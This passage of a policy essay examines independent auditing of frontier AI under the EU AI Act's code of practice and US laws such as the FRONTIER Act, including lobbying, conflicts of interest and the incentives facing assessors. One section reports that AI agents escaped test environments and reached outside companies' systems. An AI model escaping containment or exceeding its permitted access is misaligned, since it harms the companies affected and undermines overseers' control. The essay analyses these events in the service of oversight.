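- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to the risk in question. The company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the code appeared or have gone through the full assessment.
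- The company cannot appoint qualified evaluators, although it searched early (for example through a public call open for 20 business days) and promptly notified those it found. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for similar models will rarely cover a developer's strongest new model, because it usually scores higher than the one before. But a company may disregard minor gains in capability if they do not materially increase the risk, and an exempted model that has completed the rest of the assessment can apparently serve as the next reference model. Several small gains could therefore add up without outside testing.

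If a company searches for qualified outside evaluators and finds none, the code allows it to release its model without them. A shortage of evaluators therefore does not delay a release, whereas a shortage of certifiers under Europe's medical device rules left manufacturers waiting. The company also judges who is qualified, though it must explain to the AI Office why it used no outside evaluators.

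The code defines independence fairly strictly. An evaluator may not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and must be free from the developer's control in reaching its conclusions. However, the developer chooses the evaluator and may pay it, and the code doesn't specify how large a fee has to be before it creates dependence. Evaluators should have adequate time, and the code suggests 20 business days is enough for most tests. They should also have access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The developer must include the evaluators' reports in its own report to the AI Office as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

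After release, the company must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access, again unless the model is similarly safe. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days. These rules would give some protection to evaluators who fear losing access, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI.

### Who signed and who refused

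The Commission's list of signatories, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, includes Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, not those on transparency and copyright. Google welcomed changes to the final version in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* but remained concerned that the Act and the code might slow AI development in Europe.

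Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with Article 55 if it has a model with systemic risk.

Because companies could refuse to sign the code, they had bargaining power while it was being drafted. A civil society representative quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* expected the drafters to concede just enough to get the companies to sign, because without them the code would be "a joke". The Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, wrote the report with the German group LobbyControl.

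### What changed between drafts

The Commission appointed thirteen experts in September 2024 to lead the drafting, and they produced three drafts before the final text. The first promised "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and outside evaluators, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. The final version defines independence and specifies what evaluators should receive, but it no longer gives the AI Office as an example and adds the two exceptions, which make the commitment easier to avoid. A nonprofit employee told the Observatory that companies had resisted outside evaluation, though much less than they resisted the copyright rules.

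The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also dropped the proposed performance indicators in favor of more precise reporting duties, so the AI Office has more material to review but no common measure for comparing companies.

Industry influence is clearest in the list of risks. The second draft required companies to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. Google and Microsoft argued in their lobby papers, in identical wording, that this assessment should be optional, and the third draft made it optional. A *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, marked confidential, shows that AI developers also lobbied jointly. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that assessing various risks to rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary" (Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

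This evidence comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture than most of the cases above, because documents show that the companies asked for the change and that the text was then changed. Whether the change departed from the public interest, as the Act defines it, is harder to show. The Act counts harm to fundamental rights as a systemic risk, and one of its recitals mentions discrimination. But it also limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most advanced capabilities, so discrimination may not qualify, since much weaker models can discriminate. The drafters may have found the companies' legal argument convincing.

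The final text partly reversed this. Discrimination is not among the four compulsory risks, but companies must consider it when they look for other risks, and then decide whether it counts as one. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that the negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, while developers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. After a complaint from a member of the Parliament, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission about possible discrepancies between the Act and the code, according to the Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

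### Access to the drafters

Nearly 400 organisations took part in the drafting. The Observatory found that AI developers could attend special workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups, and that 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited. The other 350 or so organisations could not unmute themselves in meetings and mostly submitted questions through an online tool, where participants voted on which ones to discuss. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were possible.

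Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels (Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The claim about equal access is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, which offered dedicated workshops to AI developers and representatives of member states, though it also mentioned plans for workshops with civil society. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, the chairs and vice-chairs describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. This addresses their independence, but the Observatory mainly complained about who could talk to them.

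Giving developers more contact had a practical purpose, since they know how the models work and would have to follow the rules. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some people praised the process as inclusive but thought its speed and technical difficulty kept others from contributing.

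### The consultants

The Commission hired three organisations to help run the process: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS. All had links to companies the code would regulate. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was working on the code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services, works closely with Google and Microsoft, and owns the evaluator Faculty. CEPS's corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Google, Meta and Microsoft.

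Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. The tender had barred bidders with conflicting interests that might harm their work. The Commission did not answer the groups' questions about the consultants before they published their report, and Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing customer privacy.

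Insiders told the Observatory that the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Someone who summarises hundreds of comments can influence which ones get attention, but there is no evidence that the consultants favoured anyone. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest and that the contract was legal but might be politically problematic.

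The Commission has since faced a similar complaint about a senior appointment. In September 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the Commission chose Jim Hagemann Snabe as its AI envoy (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). Transparency International EU and other groups had raised concerns about potential conflicts of interest, including his chairmanship of a supervisory board.

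### The regulator's own evaluators

Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself instead of relying on the developer's reports. It can do so to investigate a systemic risk, or when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge compliance. The Commission may appoint experts to do this on its behalf, and the Act requires them to be independent of every AI provider.

It can draw these experts from a scientific panel that advises the AI Office. One member, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, chaired one of the groups that wrote the safety chapter. He knows the rules well, but may be asked whether rules he helped write are working. That is a reason for other members to lead such a review, though it is not a financial conflict.

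The rule for paid contractors leaves more to the Commission's judgement. In 2025 the Commission invited bids worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, including work on the code's four compulsory risks. Under the EU's Financial Regulation, it must reject a contractor whose conflicting interest could prevent independent and impartial work. The Commission hired the consultants who helped with the code under the same regulation, despite their links to developers. A stricter rule could exclude many of the few organisations able to test frontier models, because they have worked for developers or received free access from them.

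### The escaped agents and the research exemption

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Its first test concerns events that summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that the agents that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had gained access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Outside testing can itself create risks, since, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a configuration error at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had given the model real internet access.

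The scientific panel met on 9 October. On its advice, the AI Office asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). It also asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments. Both companies answered on 24 November.

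On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover models that are still being tested. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A simulated attack that accidentally reaches real companies doesn't clearly fall into either category. A Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing, but would once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

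The Commission has two further arguments. Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks from the development of their models as well as from their sale and use. By signing the code, OpenAI and Anthropic also accepted that risk management covers development before release and that they would report incidents throughout a model's life. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, so a court may have to decide whose reading is right. If the companies' reading prevails, developers could keep their most dangerous models in-house for years without the law applying.

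### Comparison with the platforms' duty

Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, treats Article 55 and platforms' duties under the DSA as a single regulatory model. Both require companies, under the Commission's supervision, to weigh public values that the law leaves largely undefined. Palumbo notes that companies have an interest in risk policies that suit them commercially, and calls their power to make these choices "quasi-regulatory" because the EU normally reserves such discretion for its own institutions. The EU's highest court limited the delegation of such discretion in its *Meroni* judgment of the 1950s. Palumbo leaves open whether the two laws exceed that limit.

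A platform falls under the DSA's duties because of its number of users, whereas an AI model can fall under the code's because of its capabilities alone, so a developer with few customers may still be covered. The code requires outside testing of the model but, unlike the DSA, it does not require a yearly audit of the company. Platforms must publish their assessments, while the code's signatories publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

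Palumbo's concern about political discretion is strongest for platforms, and many of the paper's examples involve limits on lawful speech. Whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon is a more technical question. But the code lets the developer decide how much of that risk to accept in return for the model's benefits, which is a political question.

If a very large platform builds an AI model into its service and meets the DSA's risk duties, it is presumed to have met the AI Act's too, unless significant new risks appear. A weak platform assessment that nobody challenges could therefore count under both laws.

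### A jointly funded assessor

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a system in which developers would not pay their evaluators directly, modelled on the German inspection associations known as TÜV. The first TÜV began as an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865.

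Under the plan, each leading AI company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the initial funding.

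This would remove much of each client's influence over its assessor, as random assignment did in Gujarat. Assessors paid by the fund could also meet the code's test of financial independence more easily. A steadier income might attract more assessors, leaving developers less excuse for not using one. But the industry would still supply most of the money, and a company that disliked the findings could stop contributing or limit access to its models.

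The history of TÜV only partly supports the plan. The early association insured the boilers it inspected, so a missed fault could cost it money. Modern TÜV companies sell their services to individual manufacturers, as TÜV Rheinland did to the maker of the PIP implants. Much of the harm from an AI failure would fall on people outside the fund, which is why Koivula and Tlaie also want strong liability laws. The EU, however, has abandoned a directive that would have helped consumers claim compensation for harm caused by AI.

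The plan would be stronger if the law made contributions compulsory, as it already does with the fee platforms pay for their own supervision. The AI Office could then use its evaluation powers to repeat a sample of the assessors' tests.

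## American laws and bills on frontier AI audits

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier AI developers, and a bill in Congress would make the largest developers hire assessors licensed by the government.

### Self-assessment in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act also relies on self-assessment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought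 it close to the California law.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. A draft of the state's later bill, SB 53, would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the clause shortly before the final vote. New York's RAISE bill also originally required a yearly outside audit, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill in June 2025.

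Technology companies, investors and trade groups lobbied against the RAISE Act. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, paid for advertisements against it. A political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress. The removal of the audits resembles what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which organised firms make a rule less strict. But these opponents attacked the whole bill, and legislators often drop a clause to win votes, so this does not prove that lobbying caused the removal.

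### Illinois and the audit of a company's own promises

Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have followed their own safety frameworks. These compliance audits can catch failures such as the tests that Anthropic finished three days late in 2024.

A compliance audit also gives developers a reason to promise less. An auditor can find a breach of "we will test every three months" but not of "we may consider further tests". When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it changed its stricter measures from commitments to recommendations for the whole industry. An auditor working under the Illinois law would presumably check only the commitments, so the company could now pass more easily even if the risk had not fallen.

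### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft in June 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft covered transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent verification organisations, which are private bodies the government licenses to assess developers. Seven weeks later they introduced a revised version without the whistleblower protections, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which has three tiers of duties.

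| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit |
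| Very large frontier developer | Had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the same period | Undergo an adequacy assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the bill, estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies. It also points out that a well-funded laboratory with no revenue would have had no duties under the June draft, while the July bill applies the basic duties to anyone who trains a large enough model. The higher tiers still have a revenue test, so a company that had spent $20 billion and sold almost nothing would need neither the audit nor the assessment.

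Officials could raise all these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. Raising them makes sense if computing power gets cheaper and harmless models start to exceed them. If developers instead learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the rules to those models.

The compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted records, although the developer can require the auditor to work on company premises and can restrict note-taking. The audit report must list the people involved and any conflicts of interest they have, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

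### Judging adequacy

For the top tier, the verification organisation must judge whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh this risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

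The test depends heavily on the estimated probability of an accident. Suppose a model should bring $100 billion in benefits, and the accident it might cause would cost $5 trillion. At a 1% chance of the accident, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model passes, but at 3% the loss is $150 billion and it fails. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Few assessors could therefore confidently tell 1% from 3%. The test also lets benefits to customers and shareholders offset harm to people who never used the model.

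Each organisation applying for a licence would submit a plan with its own benchmarks and methods. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Most of the rules on conflicts of interest would come later, in regulations due within 180 days of the law's passage. Developers could comment on those regulations, and the European code of practice shows how much a text can change at that stage.

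The organisation would report at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its response, and the organisation would have another seven days to give its opinion on whether that response was adequate. A bad report would not block a release, and the bill contains no fine for inadequate safeguards, although later regulations could make some corrections compulsory. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves the decision to release a dangerous model to companies with a strong incentive to release it.

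If a verification organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Breaking such an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

### What the bill changes in the payoff model

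In the payoff model introduced earlier, leniency pays an assessor when *qFT* > *pL*. The bill would affect the terms as follows.

| Term | Relevant provisions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *q*, the chance that a strict report loses the client | The developer chooses the organisation; the bill sets no minimum term and does not restrict dismissal | Unchanged |
| *F*, the yearly fee | The developer pays; regulations would set the conflict rules | Largely undecided |
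| *p*, the chance of exposure | Reports go to the government and the developer at the same time; officials can order a repeat assessment | Higher |
| *L*, the cost of exposure | The organisation can lose its licence but is immune from most lawsuits | Higher, but limited |

Simultaneous reporting addresses a weakness in current evaluations. METR and Redwood Research changed their report on the Hugging Face incident after OpenAI commented on the draft. Under the bill, a developer would not see the official report before the government did, though it could still discuss the findings while the work was under way. The power to order assessments that reproduce or validate earlier findings would allow checks similar to the re-measurement that worked in Gujarat.

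The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models the organisation had verified failed the adequacy standard. The organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer had not made. Strict reporting would therefore protect an organisation's licence better than lenient reporting. The exception might also encourage organisations to report every conceivable fault as a precaution, which would make the serious ones harder to see.

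The bill protects licensed organisations from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The immunity might attract assessors that could not survive a lawsuit, but their licence would then be the main thing they could lose.

The model shows how much that threat is worth. Suppose an organisation has *N* clients that each pay *F* for *T* more years, and exposure costs it all of them. Then *L* is *NFT*, and leniency pays when *q* > *pN*. If a strict report has a 40% chance of losing the client, an organisation with one client gains by leniency unless the chance of exposure is at least 40%. With five clients, the threshold falls to 8%. (This assumes that a strict report on one developer doesn't frighten away the others.)

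An organisation with several clients would have more reason to be strict. But the top tier has only about five companies, and officials might hesitate to revoke the licence of an organisation that assessed all of them, because the companies would have no other licensed assessor. Each company would also supply about a fifth of all the income available for this work.

Poor assessments might also go undetected. A risky model may cause no accident for years, just as a badly rated bond may not default until house prices fall, so the Under Secretary's staff would have to spot a poor assessment before anything went wrong. The bill would require the Comptroller General, who heads the congressional watchdog, to report every year on the market for verification organisations, including their number and capacity, barriers to entry and threats to their independence. These reports might reveal that the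 market had been captured, but the Comptroller General could only recommend changes.

### State laws and the bill's prospects

The July bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the bill targeted. The June draft would have displaced state rules for three years, while the July bill set no end date.

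On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal one. The full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). For audits, the change matters mainly to companies below the federal thresholds. Under the new version, a state could require an adequacy assessment of a developer that the federal law subjected only to a compliance audit.

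The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, has argued for a single national rule. Using the association's own assumptions, its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The industry has had little success against state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although the association had asked him to veto it.

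The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and is pending in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He has said he would reject federal standards that stop states from going further.

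### Private regulators that compete

The idea of licensed verification organisations comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics. In what Hadfield calls regulatory markets, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private regulators, and AI developers must buy oversight from one of them. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say private regulators could keep up with the technology and competition would push them to improve.

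Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a voluntary scheme in which a developer certified by an authorised private body would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Fathom, a nonprofit where Dean Ball was a fellow, turned the approach into model legislation. In August 2026, Fathom's chief executive and Hadfield published an opinion article, *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026).

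Fathom backed a California bill, SB 813, that would have shielded developers from liability if they met the standards of a body accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed in 2026. Connecticut's new law creates a multi-year pilot in which the consumer protection department may approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court but not protect it completely. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the approach.

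Competition improves assessments only if the buyers want accurate ones. A developer that buys a certificate mainly for legal protection wants the cheapest one that a court will accept, much as banks valued triple-A ratings partly because they reduced required capital. Protection from lawsuits also reduces what an accident would cost the developer, which weakens one of its reasons to be careful. Connecticut's more limited protection weakens that reason less. If the state published how often each organisation refused a certificate, the pilot might show whether companies favour the most lenient one.

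### Government review

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative from New Jersey, would prefer the government to review models itself. Senator Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Senate Commerce Committee again after the election, has proposed combining government and independent review. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes her October plan, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would check that a developer met the federal safeguards before it released a model.

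Compared with the FRONTIER Act, Cantwell's plan would give auditors a federal standard and require a check before release. A government tester has no client to lose, so *q* is zero. But the best AI researchers earn very high salaries, and a government without the staff to test models would have to rely on what developers told it, as the FAA did with MCAS. The plan partly addresses this by also using outside experts.

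### Whether assessors would protect the largest developers

Some critics fear that a small group of licensed assessors would protect the companies already in the market. Assessors that learned their trade at the largest developers might treat those developers' methods as the correct ones, and a newcomer with a different approach would have to pay to explain it. Licensing also limits who can become an assessor, and Stigler thought limits on entry were one of the benefits industries sought from the state.

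The FRONTIER Act's thresholds largely answer this objection. A start-up would not need a verification organisation until it had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion, so at first only the incumbents would bear the cost. The danger is greater under voluntary schemes that give certified companies legal protection, because a small company that couldn't afford a certificate would face lawsuits that its larger rivals could avoid.

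### Insurance in place of chosen referees

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, objects that under these schemes developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. It proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudged a developer would pay the claims from its own capital. In the payoff model, *L* would rise from the value of a licence to the size of the policy.

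Insurance could also encourage precautions that no single company would pay for. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant. This also protects the neighbours, but the homeowner gains nothing from their safety, while a company that insures the whole street does. An insurer covering several AI developers might also gain by paying for safety research that all of them could use. A related paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), acknowledges support from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Its author has an interest in the idea because he or she works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

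Steam boiler inspection is an encouraging precedent. The first TÜV was founded after an explosion caused by a fault that, as Koivula and Tlaie note, a qualified technician could have spotted. It insured the boilers it inspected, as did Hartford Steam Boiler, an American company founded in 1866.

Boilers were unusually well suited to inspection by insurers. There were many of them, they were fairly alike, and they exploded often enough for insurers to learn what a given fault was likely to cost. An inspector could see corrosion or a stuck valve, and an explosion rarely destroyed much beyond the site. The top tier of AI developers has about five members, and there is no record of catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. The developers' models may also share weaknesses, so one newly discovered flaw could lead to claims against all of them at once.

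Another difficulty is that an accident could cause far more damage than a policy covers. An insurer that sold a $1 billion policy would pay only 1% of a $100 billion loss and have little reason to care about the rest. A larger compulsory policy would help, but the insurer could not pay out more than its capital and reinsurance. A government guarantee for losses above some limit might bring insurers into the market, but taxpayers would then cover the largest losses, as they do for banks through deposit insurance and bailouts. An insurer also pays only what the developer legally owes, so a law that shielded developers from lawsuits would weaken the insurer's interest in safety.

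Insurers are moving away from AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, which cites the Financial Times. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the technology was too much of a "black box". But Hartford Steam Boiler, now part of Munich Re, began selling AI liability cover to small and medium businesses in March 2026 (AI Central's *The coverage gap*). Its examples of possible claims include a slippery floor caused by an AI-managed heating system and a faulty installation guide written by a chatbot.

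*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the retreat mainly to a lack of information. Insurers cannot see which models a customer runs or whether the controls it describes exist, so they cannot price the risk. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never developed a way to verify their customers' security. CSIS therefore proposes licensed verifiers and a federal guarantee.

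If CSIS is right, insurance cannot replace verification organisations yet, because insurers would need them first. But insurers, rather than developers, could hire the verifiers. An insurer wants to know about faults because it pays for losses, so a verifier would be much less likely to lose its client over a strict report. The developer could still look for a less demanding insurer, and one eager for business might accept too low a premium, but that insurer would be risking its own money.

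### Support from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both support outside audits, although the industry fought audit clauses in New York and California. On a favourable reading, the companies believe the risks are serious and want a law to bind their rivals as well. Anthropic's argument that a careful developer cannot safely pause alone supports a rule that binds every developer.

On a less favourable reading, a company gives up little by accepting an audit. A compliance audit checks whether a company has kept promises it wrote itself, and under the July version of the FRONTIER Act a developer would choose its own assessor while escaping stricter state rules. Both readings may be partly true, and a company may want strict audits for its rivals but lenient terms for itself.

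The companies' contracts and lobbying on details are better evidence than their general support. Reuters reported that both companies sought strict control over publication in their October talks with evaluators, which fits the less favourable reading, though both disputed parts of the report. The clearest test would be how they responded to a proposal to let the government assign verification organisations or to require its consent before a developer dismissed one. Either measure would reduce *q*, which the FRONTIER Act does not change.
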